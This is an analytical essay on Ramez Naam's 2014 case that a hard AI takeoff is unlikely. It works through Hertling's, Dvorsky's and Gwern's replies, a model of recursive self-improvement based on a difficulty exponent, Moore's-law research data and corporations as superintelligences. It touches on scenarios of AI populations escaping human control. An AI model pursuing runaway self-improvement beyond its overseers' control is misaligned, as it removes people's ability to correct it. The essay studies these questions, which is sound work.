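# Ramez Naam's argument that the singularity is further than it appears

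## What Naam argued in 2014 and what he argued against

Ramez Naam is an Egyptian-born American technologist and science fiction writer who spent 13 years as a computer scientist at Microsoft, where he led teams working on Outlook, Internet Explorer and Bing. His Nexus novels feature brain implants and uploaded minds, and he has taught at a private institute called Singularity University. People therefore tended to assume he expected a technological singularity, a moment when machines more intelligent than people start to change the world faster than people can follow. In February 2014, Naam explained in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* why he did not expect one for a long time.

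### The loop argument

The claim Naam rejected goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

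At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993). He also wrote that once intelligences greater than ours drive progress, they will create still more intelligent entities, and will do it in less time than their own creation took. Vinge (2010) repeated that he would be surprised to see the singularity before 2005 or after 2030.

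The argument requires only that people build one machine that is better than they are at designing machines. The machine does not have to be conscious, and nobody has to discover new physics. From then on, the designer is software, which can study its own design, work without rest and run faster whenever it gets faster hardware.

Suppose the first machine takes two years to build a successor twice as capable as itself, and each later machine does the same in half the time of the one before. The steps last two years, one year, six months and so on, with the eleventh taking about 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. However many steps there are, they take no more than four years in total. In general, if the first step takes time T and each later step takes a fraction k of the previous one, with k below 1, the total is no more than T/(1 − k). Physical limits would end the series somewhere,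 but a believer in the loop does not need it to run forever, because twenty doublings already multiply the starting capability about a million times.

The whole result depends on k. If k is exactly 1, capability doubles every two years, so it grows fast but does not become infinite at any date. If k is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Good and Vinge gave reasons to think that a better designer works faster, but much less reason to think that the next design is no harder than the last. Naam attacked the second claim.

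### Hard and soft takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. People who write about it disagree about how fast it might go. In a hard takeoff, also known as FOOM, machine intelligence rises from roughly human to vastly superhuman within minutes, days or weeks. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades.

Naam thought a hard takeoff almost certainly would not happen. He gave two main reasons. The difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the intelligence of the minds being designed, and companies such as Intel already use superhuman collective intelligence to improve their own tools without causing runaway growth in intelligence. He accepted that smarter-than-human machines are possible, writing that brains are matter and that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents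 a mind from running on something else. He also thought such machines were a long way off, which is a separate claim from the one about hard takeoff because they could improve slowly or very fast whenever they arrived.

He made the case in guest posts on the blog of Charlie Stross, another science fiction writer. The follow-up, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, set out the difficulty argument with graphs by a reader, Paul Baumbart. Naam later published a revised version of the first post on his own site, with different arithmetic in its main example. That version also contains two sentences that are unrelated to the surrounding text and look like insertions by someone else, one about AI shaping "diverse industries" and one about platforms and anonymous operations. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes passages from both posts in their 2014 wording.

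William Hertling, also a science fiction writer, quickly wrote a rebuttal, and by 15 February SelfAwarePatterns' *Hertling says singularity closer than appears, and a brief comment* (2014) was pointing readers to it. Hertling agreed with Naam about the hard takeoff and added his own reason, that testing takes time. Suppose the first AI fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse, one round of improvement takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. This assumes that every test uses all 10,000 computers. Researchers usually try an idea on a much smaller network first, so the real delay could be much shorter, though there would still be one.

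Hertling disagreed with Naam about the soft takeoff, which he thought both likely and enough to worry about. Naam had pointed out that the first human-level AI would be no match for the tens of thousands of people who built it. Hertling replied that software can be copied. Chess programs on ordinary hardware had been able to beat the strongest players since 2005, and millions of computers could run them, compared with perhaps a few thousand very strong human players. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. So a single AI could become a population of AIs in two decades, all thinking faster than people. Hertling considered that a singularity even without an intelligence explosion.

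### The objection to the word

Naam objected to the word "singularity" itself. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, published on the website io9 in 2014, he argued about the term with George Dvorsky, who wrote on futurism for the site. Naam said that a singularity in mathematics is a divide-by-zero, a point at which a value goes from finite to infinite, and that being twice as smart as a human does not mean you can make yourself infinitely smart. He also disliked the religious tone the word had picked up, with people invoking the singularity as the coming answer to illness, poverty and climate change. He wrote a separate piece on the subject, *Top Five Reasons "The Singularity" Is A Misnomer*, but Hertling's reply mentions only the other two essays as guest posts for Stross.

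The mathematical half of the complaint is fair for most uses of "singularity", but the word fits a literal reading of Vinge's loop quite well, because the idealised loop contains a division by zero. In the example above, where each generation doubles capability in half the time the last one took, capability after t years is 4/(4 − t) times the starting level whenever a new generation is finished. At t = 4 the formula divides by zero, as 1/x does at x = 0, which is the example the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* uses to explain the term. Naam's real disagreement was with the assumption that k stays below 1.

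Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming a jump to infinity, only a rise to something very high fairly quickly. He understood "singularity" as a term borrowed from cosmology, where an event horizon is the boundary past which an observer cannot see into a black hole, and so as a limit on prediction. Naam's point about infinity does not apply to this meaning, which is close to Vinge's own. Dvorsky was still happy to replace the term with something like "machine intelligence explosion", and Naam welcomed the more specific language.

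### The case for a long wait

Naam considered two ways of making a digital mind, designing it in software and copying a human brain. He thought digital minds were far off because he saw serious obstacles to both, and these obstacles have little to do with loops.

Naam's first point about design was that nobody knew how to build a sentient AI. Theories of AI had been around for decades, and none had produced anything resembling sentience, the capacity to feel and have experiences. He called the approach of his friend Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, very promising, but wanted to see it work first. Hertling agreed that the problem was hard but compared it to flight. People built gliders for nearly a century before powered engines made aeroplanes practical, and AI might likewise be missing one key technology. He added that evolution had produced sentient creatures without any theory of how to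 do it.

The comparison has held up well. Developers built the general-purpose systems of the 2020s by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and they didn't have to settle what sentience is to do it. Neural networks were already an old idea in 2014, and the biggest change since then was in how much computing power and data people used to train them.

Naam also argued that nobody would pay for a sentient machine. Google Search, which he thought was almost certainly the most successful AI in the world, was not built with sentience as a goal, and neither was Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*. He argued that making such systems sentient would take an open-ended research project, possibly decades long, for no obvious return. He asked whether anyone would want a self-driving car that had opinions and might ask for a raise or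 refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. Commenters at SelfAwarePatterns agreed, and one remarked that humans already provide the world with human-equivalent intelligence.

Hertling thought there was plenty of incentive. Some of his evidence was weak, such as the billions going into the US BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project, which are mainly efforts to understand the brain, and a show of hands at a conference where more than half the audience said they would like Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend. His better argument was about what useful products have to do. A self-driving car needs the initiative to find a faster route or avoid an accident. A customer service agent has to please the customer while keeping costs down, which means weighing goals and choosing how to meet them. Companies would want these abilities whether or not they wanted a machine with feelings.

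Naam also expected ethics to slow the work "tremendously". Anyone who built a sentient machine would have to ask whether turning it off was murder, whether they could experiment on it, and whether it deserved privacy or a vote. He doubted investors or universities would want to deal with these questions. Hertling accepted that the problems were real, but observed that ethical problems had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs, biological weapons or the internal combustion engine.

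Naam was more sympathetic to the optimists on copying a brain, which would avoid the need to understand it. An IBM simulation on 147,456 processors had modelled 1.6 billion neurons, roughly the number in a cat's brain, at about one six-hundredth of real speed. By his figures, a human brain has about sixty times as many neurons. With computers getting a hundred times faster every decade, the gap in both size and speed would close in about 23 years, which fits his own estimate that a fast enough machine would be on sale by 2035 to 2040.

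Even a fast enough computer would need a detailed scan of a brain to simulate. The best scanners that leave the patient alive could not see anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and Naam saw no sign that they would reach single synapses, the connections between neurons, within a century. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth had shown him a method that did reach them, but it destroys the brain by hardening the tissue with plastic and cutting it into slices 30 nanometres thick. It was also unclear how much detail a working copy needs. The simulations of the time left out the receptors on which antidepressants and alcohol act. They also left out glial cells, once thought only to support neurons but by then known to play a part in thinking, and the electric fields through which neurons affect neighbours they have no connection to. Naam believed that uploading was possible but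 expected the first attempts to go subtly wrong.

Hertling used the 2035 to 2040 estimate as if Naam had agreed that uploads would be feasible by then. Naam had estimated only when computers would be powerful enough, and he had listed how to scan a brain and how much detail to simulate as open problems. His caution looks right so far, since no one had uploaded a human brain by December 2026, and the AI systems developed by then did not rely on brain scans.

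### Sentience and general ability

Naam's forecast about incentives was badly wrong for general-purpose AI. He wrote in his revised text that very little work was being done on "strong AI" because nobody had a reason to do it. Ethical doubts about machine minds have not stopped companies and investors from since putting hundreds of billions of dollars into general-purpose AI, much of it into chips and data centres.

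Another forecast in the same essay was much more accurate. Naam expected strong demand for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people on its owner's behalf. He thought it could be "all artifice", without being conscious, and that customers would probably prefer it that way. Assistants of roughly this kind are now ordinary products. People still disagree about whether any of them has experiences, but companies didn't have to settle that question to build them.

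Both forecasts come from the same few paragraphs, and one went wrong because Naam treated two sets of traits as one. The minds he discussed were sentient, self-aware and self-motivated, and they also reasoned at or above the human level. His points about incentives and ethics concern sentience and motivation, not reasoning. A car that wants a raise is a bad product because it has wants of its own, and switching off a machine is a moral problem only if the machine can be harmed. Neither point gives a company a reason to avoid a machine that reasons well about many subjects. A good secretary needs that broad competence, so the demand Naam predicted for assistants was already demand for general ability.

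Naam himself cited evidence for separating intelligence from sentience. People once supposed, he wrote, that a machine would have to be sentient to play chess, prove theorems or recognise speech, and each time they were mistaken. He did not extend the pattern to general reasoning, or to AI research itself. Hertling, on the other side of the debate, made much the same connection, arguing that flexible agents would need "something like opinions and sentience". Dvorsky objected to it in the io9 debate, complaining that people kept bringing human-like reasoning and sentience into a discussion that needed neither. But he went too far in the other direction, expecting the danger to come from powerful but narrow expert systems, whereas the assistants that followed were general.

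Good's loop requires a machine that is good at designing machines, and that machine doesn't need to be sentient either. Once companies had a commercial reason to build one, Naam's case against a sudden takeoff had to rest on how hard the design work is.

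## Does building a smarter mind get harder faster than minds get smarter?

Naam's argument about the design work starts with computational chemistry, which has used computers since the 1950s to predict how atoms and molecules behave. He pointed out that a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, yet simulating a drug inside the body or designing a new material on a computer is still hard. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. This is impractical for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. Even the fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to the square of the system's size, so doubling the size quadruples the time. Naam thought designing a mind was probably a problem of this kind, and added that an AI using approximations to redesign itself might get the answer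 wrong.

"Non-linear" covers a very wide range of difficulty, though. With a trillion times more computing power, a method that scales as N² can handle a system a million times larger, but a method whose work doubles with every extra electron can handle only about 40 more electrons.

In his io9 debate with Dvorsky, Naam leaned towards the exponential end of this range. He cited NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities (the travelling salesman problem), for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every large case. He said that exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress on these problems. He also cited "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that drug discovery has slowed even as companies spend more on it. This is better evidence for his argument because it concerns the productivity of research rather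 than the running time of an algorithm. But drug companies also have to run long trials on patients and satisfy regulators, so the slowdown doesn't only reflect how hard new ideas are to find.

People who take the intelligence explosion more seriously than Naam agree that this is the right question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better minds get when they work on improving minds.

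### Baumbart's model

In his follow-up post, Naam wrote that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. The difficulty might rise with the square or cube of intelligence, or exponentially. Paul Baumbart graphed what would happen in each case. Gwern quotes definitions in which intelligence means "ability to do A.I. R&D" and a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2.

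Those definitions are enough to reconstruct the calculation. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I^p, where p is the difficulty exponent. Each mind has the same fixed period in which to design its successor, and a mind that is twice as intelligent does twice as much work in that period. A mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2, so it can do 2^p units of work. A mind of level I can do I times as much, so it can build a successor of level L, where L^p = 2^p × I. This gives

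L = 2 × I^(1/p).

If p is 1, each generation is twice as intelligent as the last. If p is 2, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching a limit of 4. The step from 2 to 2.83 is a gain of 41%, and the next is 19%. These gains match Naam's revised text, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it designs a successor 40% better than itself, that successor designs one 19% better, and the series approaches double the first AI's intelligence. Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it.

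Naam's original post said that the AI would be able to design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself", which baffled Gwern, since an AI could always copy itself and get 100%. You get 70%, or √2/2, if you assume that a team of level 1 can build only a mind of level 1 in one period. A mind of level 2 would then build one of level √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of 2. But the example begins with a team of level 1 that has just built a mind of level 2, so the next mind should be at level 2.83 instead of 1.41. The correction replaces the decline with a series of shrinking gains, which doesn't undermine Naam's argument.

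### How much depends on p

Intelligence stops rising when a mind can only just build its own equal, which happens at 2^(p/(p−1)) times the original team's intelligence. This formula and the calculations that follow extend Baumbart's model and are not Naam's own. The limit is 2.83 if p is 3, 4 if p is 2, 8 if p is 1.5, and 2,048 if p is 1.1. Shrinking gains can therefore still end far above the original team's level. If p is 1.1, the tenth generation is already about 108 times as intelligent as the team, and if each generation takes a week, most people would call that a hard takeoff.

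The ceiling also depends on every mind having the same amount of time and computing power. If p is 2 and each mind gets ten times as many computers, the ceiling rises from 4 to 40. If the number of computers doubles with every generation, there is no ceiling, and the levels are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Naam acknowledged that the graphs left out the benefit of new hardware arriving over time.

A less realistic assumption is that every mind starts its design from nothing. A mind at the ceiling spends its whole period working out how to build a mind like itself, although it already has the design. Real researchers keep what earlier researchers found. If work accumulates in this way, reaching level I takes a total of I^p units of work, and a mind of level I adds to the total at a rate of I. Differentiating the total gives p × I^(p−1) × dI/dt = I, and therefore

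dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p.

Intelligence now has no ceiling for any value of p. It grows exponentially if p is 1, by a constant amount each year if p is 2, and more and more slowly if p is above 2. Each doubling takes 2^(p−1) times as long as the one before. This factor is the ratio k from Vinge's loop, and it is below 1 only if p is below 1. The table shows how much p matters if the first doubling takes a month.

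| Difficulty exponent p | Ceiling if each design starts afresh | Length of each doubling compared with the last, if work accumulates | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 | none | the same | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 1.07 times | 14 months |
| 1.5 | 8 | 1.41 times | 6 years |
| 2 | 4 | 2 times | 85 years |
| 3 | 2.83 | 4 times | 29,000 years |

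The essay *Why AI may not foom* puts the dividing line in the same place. It groups improvements into tiers that each double the quality of an AI's software, and finds that doublings come at a steady pace if each tier is about twice as hard as the one before. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies a more general equation, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to some power of current ability. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if that power is above 1. The power here is 2 − p, so p must again be below 1 for this to happen.

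Naam was therefore right that the loop can't speed up on fixed hardware if difficulty grows faster than linearly. But a loop that is slowing down can still be fast. If p is 2, his conclusion is very safe, since ten doublings would take almost three years even if the first took only a day. If p is 1.1, the same start would give ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, in two weeks.

### More computers and good-enough answers

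Gwern reads Naam as offering one version of a general argument from computational complexity. In this argument, problems get much harder as they get larger, so even the best AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. The rewards for doing so would be slight, so AIs would change little. Gwern rejects nearly every step, but Naam did not conclude that AIs would change little. He wrote that digital minds of human ability would be "a big deal", so part of Gwern's reply addresses a stronger claim than Naam's.

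Gwern's point about the fixed amount of computation in Baumbart's graph does apply to Naam. Gwern notes that the same relationship can be described as a steep rise in the computation needed for each doubling of intelligence. Growth then doesn't have to converge to a limit, because an AI can get more computers. This is correct, and it removes the ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth will be fast, because somebody has to make, install and power the computers. With p at 2 and work accumulating, keeping the doubling time constant means doubling the number of computers each time, so ten doublings need 1,024 times as many. A rich company might manage that over many years, but could hardly do it in a few weeks.

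Like Hertling, Gwern emphasises that software can be copied. When an AI first becomes as good as a human researcher, its copies can give AI research a sudden boost, especially if its owner already has enough hardware to run many of them. After that, running more copies requires more computers, so hardware is again a limit.

Gwern also argues that hard problems often have easy versions. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but by 2007 people had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An AI trying to improve itself only needs a better design than the one it has, not the best possible one. Naam had already allowed for approximation in his chemistry example and still got N², so good approximations don't settle how fast the difficulty rises, though they do make exponential difficulty a much less natural guess.

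A small advantage can have large effects. Gwern estimates that the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, which may not seem enough to explain how much more humans have changed the planet. If that is a fair guide, even Baumbart's ceiling of 4 could be enormously important, because a single machine would have four times the research ability of an entire AI team. An AI could therefore matter a great deal even if it stopped improving, but this doesn't make it improve any faster.

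### A high level without infinity

Dvorsky objects that nobody was claiming a jump to infinity, and Gwern adds that a runaway train only has to escape its operators' control, not reach the speed of light. Good himself seems to have expected diminishing returns. According to Gwern, Good speculated that if a certain sum would buy a machine as intelligent as a human, twice that sum would buy one more intelligent than a human.

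The mathematics supports them on this point. Ord proves that if there is any minimum time for one round of improvement, ability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however much each round adds. Training a new model or building a new chip always takes some time, so a literal singularity is very unlikely. But ability can still grow extremely fast if p is low. With p at 0.5 in Baumbart's original version, where each generation takes the same amount of time, the levels are 1, 2, 8, 128 and 32,768, and the next is over two billion.

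However, Dvorsky's reply did little to rebut the difficulty argument. Naam modeled how quickly the gains shrink, and Dvorsky gave little reason to think they shrink slowly. He suggested that running many processors in parallel could make up for a shortage of processing power, and said he was still "on the fence" about a fast takeoff.

### Proteins and 3-SAT

Some of Naam's examples look different now. He listed protein folding among the problems that had resisted decades of work, and he wrote in a follow-up post that some important cases of it are exponentially difficult. Gwern answers by pointing to AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It was trained on the many structures that biologists had already worked out, and it compares related proteins from different species rather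 than simulating the motion of every atom. Natural proteins are also much easier to predict than the worst case because they have evolved to fold reliably.

AlphaFold shows that a useful answer can take much less computation than an exact one. But its training data took biologists decades to collect, and it predicts a protein's final shape, which is only one part of the chemistry Naam discussed. Predicting what a drug will do inside a patient is still hard. An AI redesigning itself might find similar shortcuts, but it might also have to wait for slow experiments before it could use them.

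The other change concerns Naam's remark about NP-hard problems. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. It has since been refuted (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's algorithm, and the result has a computer-checked proof.

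Naam's rule that exponentially more computing power yields only linear progress is therefore false for 3-SAT once the problems are large enough, but no computer could store a problem big enough for the new method to help. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, also notes that the refutation would not establish that P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. That question is still open. Gwern had ranked changes in the theory, including surprising answers to open conjectures, as the least useful way around a complexity barrier in practice, and the refutation fits that ranking well.

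How the refutation came about matters more to Naam's argument than the new running time. An AI made a major discovery about 3-SAT without first being able to solve enormous 3-SAT problems. Researching a hard problem and solving large cases of it are separate tasks, and we can't infer much about the difficulty of one from the difficulty of the other.

### From hard problems to the design of minds

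Naam's argument needs a connection between computational complexity and the difficulty of designing a mind. Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of the input to a precisely stated problem. In chemistry, that size, N, is the size of the system being simulated. Mind design has no obvious equivalent of N, because designing a mind that is twice as good at research does not amount to solving the same problem with twice as much input. Naam introduced N² "by analogy", which does not justify setting p to 2 instead of 1.1 or 0.7.

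Complexity limits also apply to people. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as they had better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. If building a mind required an exact solution to a gigantic NP-hard problem, evolution could not have produced brains, nor engineers the AI systems of the 2020s. These successes don't show how hard the next improvement is.

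The value of p also depends on how intelligence is measured. Ord uses chess to show how the same progress can look linear or exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, if you define a new intelligence score as the square of the old one, a difficulty of I² becomes linear in the new score, though the machines haven't changed. Baumbart avoided this problem by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so that a mind of level 2 does twice the research of a mind of level 1. This gives p a definite value, but you can't estimate it from a feeling about how hard it would be to become twice as clever.

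It is still reasonable to expect improvements to get harder, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. The slowdown in drug discovery and the growing research effort behind Moore's law are some evidence for this. But the loop speeds up even when improvements get harder, as long as each doubling of research ability takes less than twice the work of the one before. To rule out a hard takeoff on these grounds, Naam needs p to be well above 1, and only measurements of AI research itself can show whether it is.

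## Are corporations already self-improving superhuman minds?

Naam's second argument concerns a self-improvement loop that is already running, so it doesn't depend on a guess about difficulty. Companies combine many people and machines to solve problems that no individual could, and some use this collective intelligence to improve their own tools. Naam's favourite example was Intel, which had tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors and better design software. The new processors then ran the new software to design the next generation. This loop helped drive Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Naam found this progress awesome, but he didn't consider it a hard takeoff, because the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

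*When Machines Improve Machines*, by Magnus Vinding, quotes a fuller version that Naam wrote in 2010, in which he added that Google's revenue, workforce and number of servers were growing more slowly in percentage terms as the company got bigger, and that the same was true of Intel. He concluded that positive feedback loops tend to run into negative ones. Company growth is weak evidence about intelligence, though, since it can slow for lack of customers rather than lack of ideas. Moore's law is much better evidence because it measures what Intel was trying to improve.

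Naam said that the first smarter-than-human AI would be less capable than its makers. He counted as makers both the programmers and the people who had advanced metallurgy and photolithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon), tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in all. He wrote that such an AI wouldn't take over the world but might get good job offers from the organisations that built it.

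A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) thought the Intel example worked against Naam, because Intel's collective intelligence was growing exponentially. But exponential growth can be too slow to be an explosion. A post on the Princeton CITP blog gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% annual interest, which grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. At 1% an hour, the same account would double every three days. To apply Intel's example to AI, we need to know why Intel's self-improvement loop took two years per doubling.

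### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. The final version of the paper (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) gives the same 18-fold figure.

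The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which research is included. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, largely because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. The industry-wide figure is a fairer measure of difficulty, since Intel's engineers could also build on other companies' discoveries.

Naam was therefore right that the improvements got harder, but they did so quite slowly. Forty-three years contain about 21.5 two-year doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling has to add another 32 million times the original density. It would be strange if that took no more people than the first doubling.

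We can put the 14% into the model from the previous section, though Bloom and colleagues did not do this. In that model, each doubling takes 2^p times as much work as the last. The 14% gives a p of 0.19, far below 1, the value at which the loop stops speeding up. The true p is higher, because better tools also helped each researcher do more. But for p to reach 1, the last doubling would have needed about three million times as much work as the first. Research effort grew 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 would have had to do about 165,000 times as much work as one in 1971.

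So difficulty alone does not explain why Intel's loop never sped up. This p compares work with transistors, but Naam's argument depends on a p that compares work with research ability. Doubling the transistors on a chip did not come close to doubling the ability of the people who designed the next one. If better chips had added a further 14% to research ability with each doubling, the industry could have kept up the pace without any more researchers. Instead, companies increased their research effort by about 7% a year. The pace of Moore's law depended on the supply of human researchers, and AI could change that supply.

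Chips have continued to improve since 2014, but more slowly. Nvidia's largest processors had about 7 billion transistors in 2014 and 208 billion in 2024, though the later ones are two pieces of silicon joined together. The number on each piece doubled about every two and a half years. Intel, Naam's best example of a self-improving company, did worse and could not keep up a constant pace. It had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre manufacturing process in about 2016, but did not make such chips in large numbers until 2019, and by then the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had overtaken it. In 2024 Intel lost nearly $19 billion, and Nvidia took its place in the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

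### Better tools for the same engineers

More than five years before Naam's posts, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or got sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not study. He guessed, while admitting that he did not work at Intel, that it would make little difference. A doubling that normally took 18 months would take perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. One commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on old computers, because engineers have to simulate such a complicated design to find its errors before they make it. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many old machines and spend a little more, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder.

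The commenter had a point about simulation, but the work people still do limits how much any tool can help. Suppose a design cycle takes 24 months, half of it human work and half computation. If computers become ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 13.2 months. If they become infinitely fast, it falls to 12 months, which only doubles the pace. In general, if people's work takes up a fraction h of the cycle, better tools can't speed it up by more than a factor of 1/h. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

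This limit disappears if the engineers run on the chips. Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's employees and customers were all uploaded minds, and that its robots got faster at the same rate as its computers. The first doubling takes 18 months and the second takes nine, because everyone now thinks twice as fast. This is Vinge's loop with k at one half, so all the doublings together take no more than 36 months. Adding the 14% rise in difficulty only raises k to 0.57 and the total to 42 months.

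Yudkowsky said that none of this would happen, and physical limits would stop it in any case. The economist Robin Hanson complained in the comments that the model was "extremely stark", and pointed out that a loop in which each factor encourages the next does not have to accelerate. Intel's real loop is a good example. But Yudkowsky had identified the main difference between Intel and an AI that designs AIs. Better chips improved the engineers' tools but not the engineers themselves, whereas an AI that does the engineers' job can itself run on the better chips.

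Physical work would still take time. Suppose the 24 months consist of 12 months of human work, six of computation and six of making and testing chips. If software did all the human work instantly and the computation also became instantaneous, the cycle would still last six months. That is four times as fast as before, and any further speedup would require faster factories. Intel's history is a reasonable guide to these physical delays, but they matter less for an AI that improves only its own software.

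### Ten thousand copies

Hertling's argument for a soft takeoff undermines his reason for ruling out a hard one, which is that the first AI would need 1.4 years to test 1,000 ideas one at a time. He expected the number of computers needed to run the AI to fall from 10,000 to one over twenty years. If he is right, someone who still had 10,000 computers could then run 10,000 copies, or perhaps make a single AI think up to 10,000 times faster.

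They could also test ideas in parallel. After ten years, when the AI needs only 100 computers, they could run 100 of the 12-hour tests at once and test all 1,000 ideas in five days. After twenty years, they could finish in 12 hours. Hertling did not do this calculation, and it assumes that the AI hasn't become larger. But it suggests that slow testing is a strong argument against a hard takeoff only while the AI needs nearly all the available computers.

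Hertling's figure of twenty years assumed that computing power would double every 18 months. At one doubling every two and a half years, the same 10,000-fold improvement would take about 33 years. But he was too cautious about how soon many copies of an AI could run. Developers in the 2020s use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a large model but need far fewer to run a copy of it, so the computers that trained the model can run a great many copies as soon as it is finished, without waiting for faster chips.

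This weakens Naam's point that the first smarter-than-human AI would be no match for its makers. His point holds for one copy of the AI, but not necessarily for 10,000. The AI also wouldn't have to repeat everything its makers did. The chips already incorporate the metallurgists' discoveries, so the AI would compete only with the much smaller number of people working on the next improvement. Naam's joke about job offers also works against him a little, since an AI that joins the company that built it makes that company better at building AI.

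Hertling thought that a population of fast AIs with motives unlike ours would create a future we could not foresee and probably could not control. Naam's best reply comes from his io9 debate with Dvorsky, where he said that people already live with "semi-autonomous super-human intelligences" in the form of corporations. He added that people had developed defences against other technologies that get out of hand, such as filters for spam. But companies consist of people, who have human motives and work at human speed, so they are much easier to restrain than the AIs Hertling described.

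### Whether companies count as superintelligences

Other writers have explained why companies are a poor model for superintelligence in general, though they weren't replying to Naam. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished collective superintelligences from minds that are superhuman in speed or quality. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition of the collective kind as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing company can meet this definition, because it would have to vastly outperform every current system, including itself. The definition may settle whether to call Intel a superintelligence, but not how fast Intel can improve.

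Bostrom's point about the limits of groups is more useful. Groups do best on problems that they can split into parts. Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a passage on problems that groups can't solve this way, because the parts depend on each other and no intermediate steps can be checked separately. Bostrom suggested that some strategy, art and scientific breakthroughs might be like this. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of Einstein's general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent. Nobody can test that, and even Einstein needed help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

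Yudkowsky gives a clearer pair of examples in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat one of the best players in the world. This helps Naam, since his collective intelligences include machines as well as people, but DeepMind got past the limits of its staff by building an AI.

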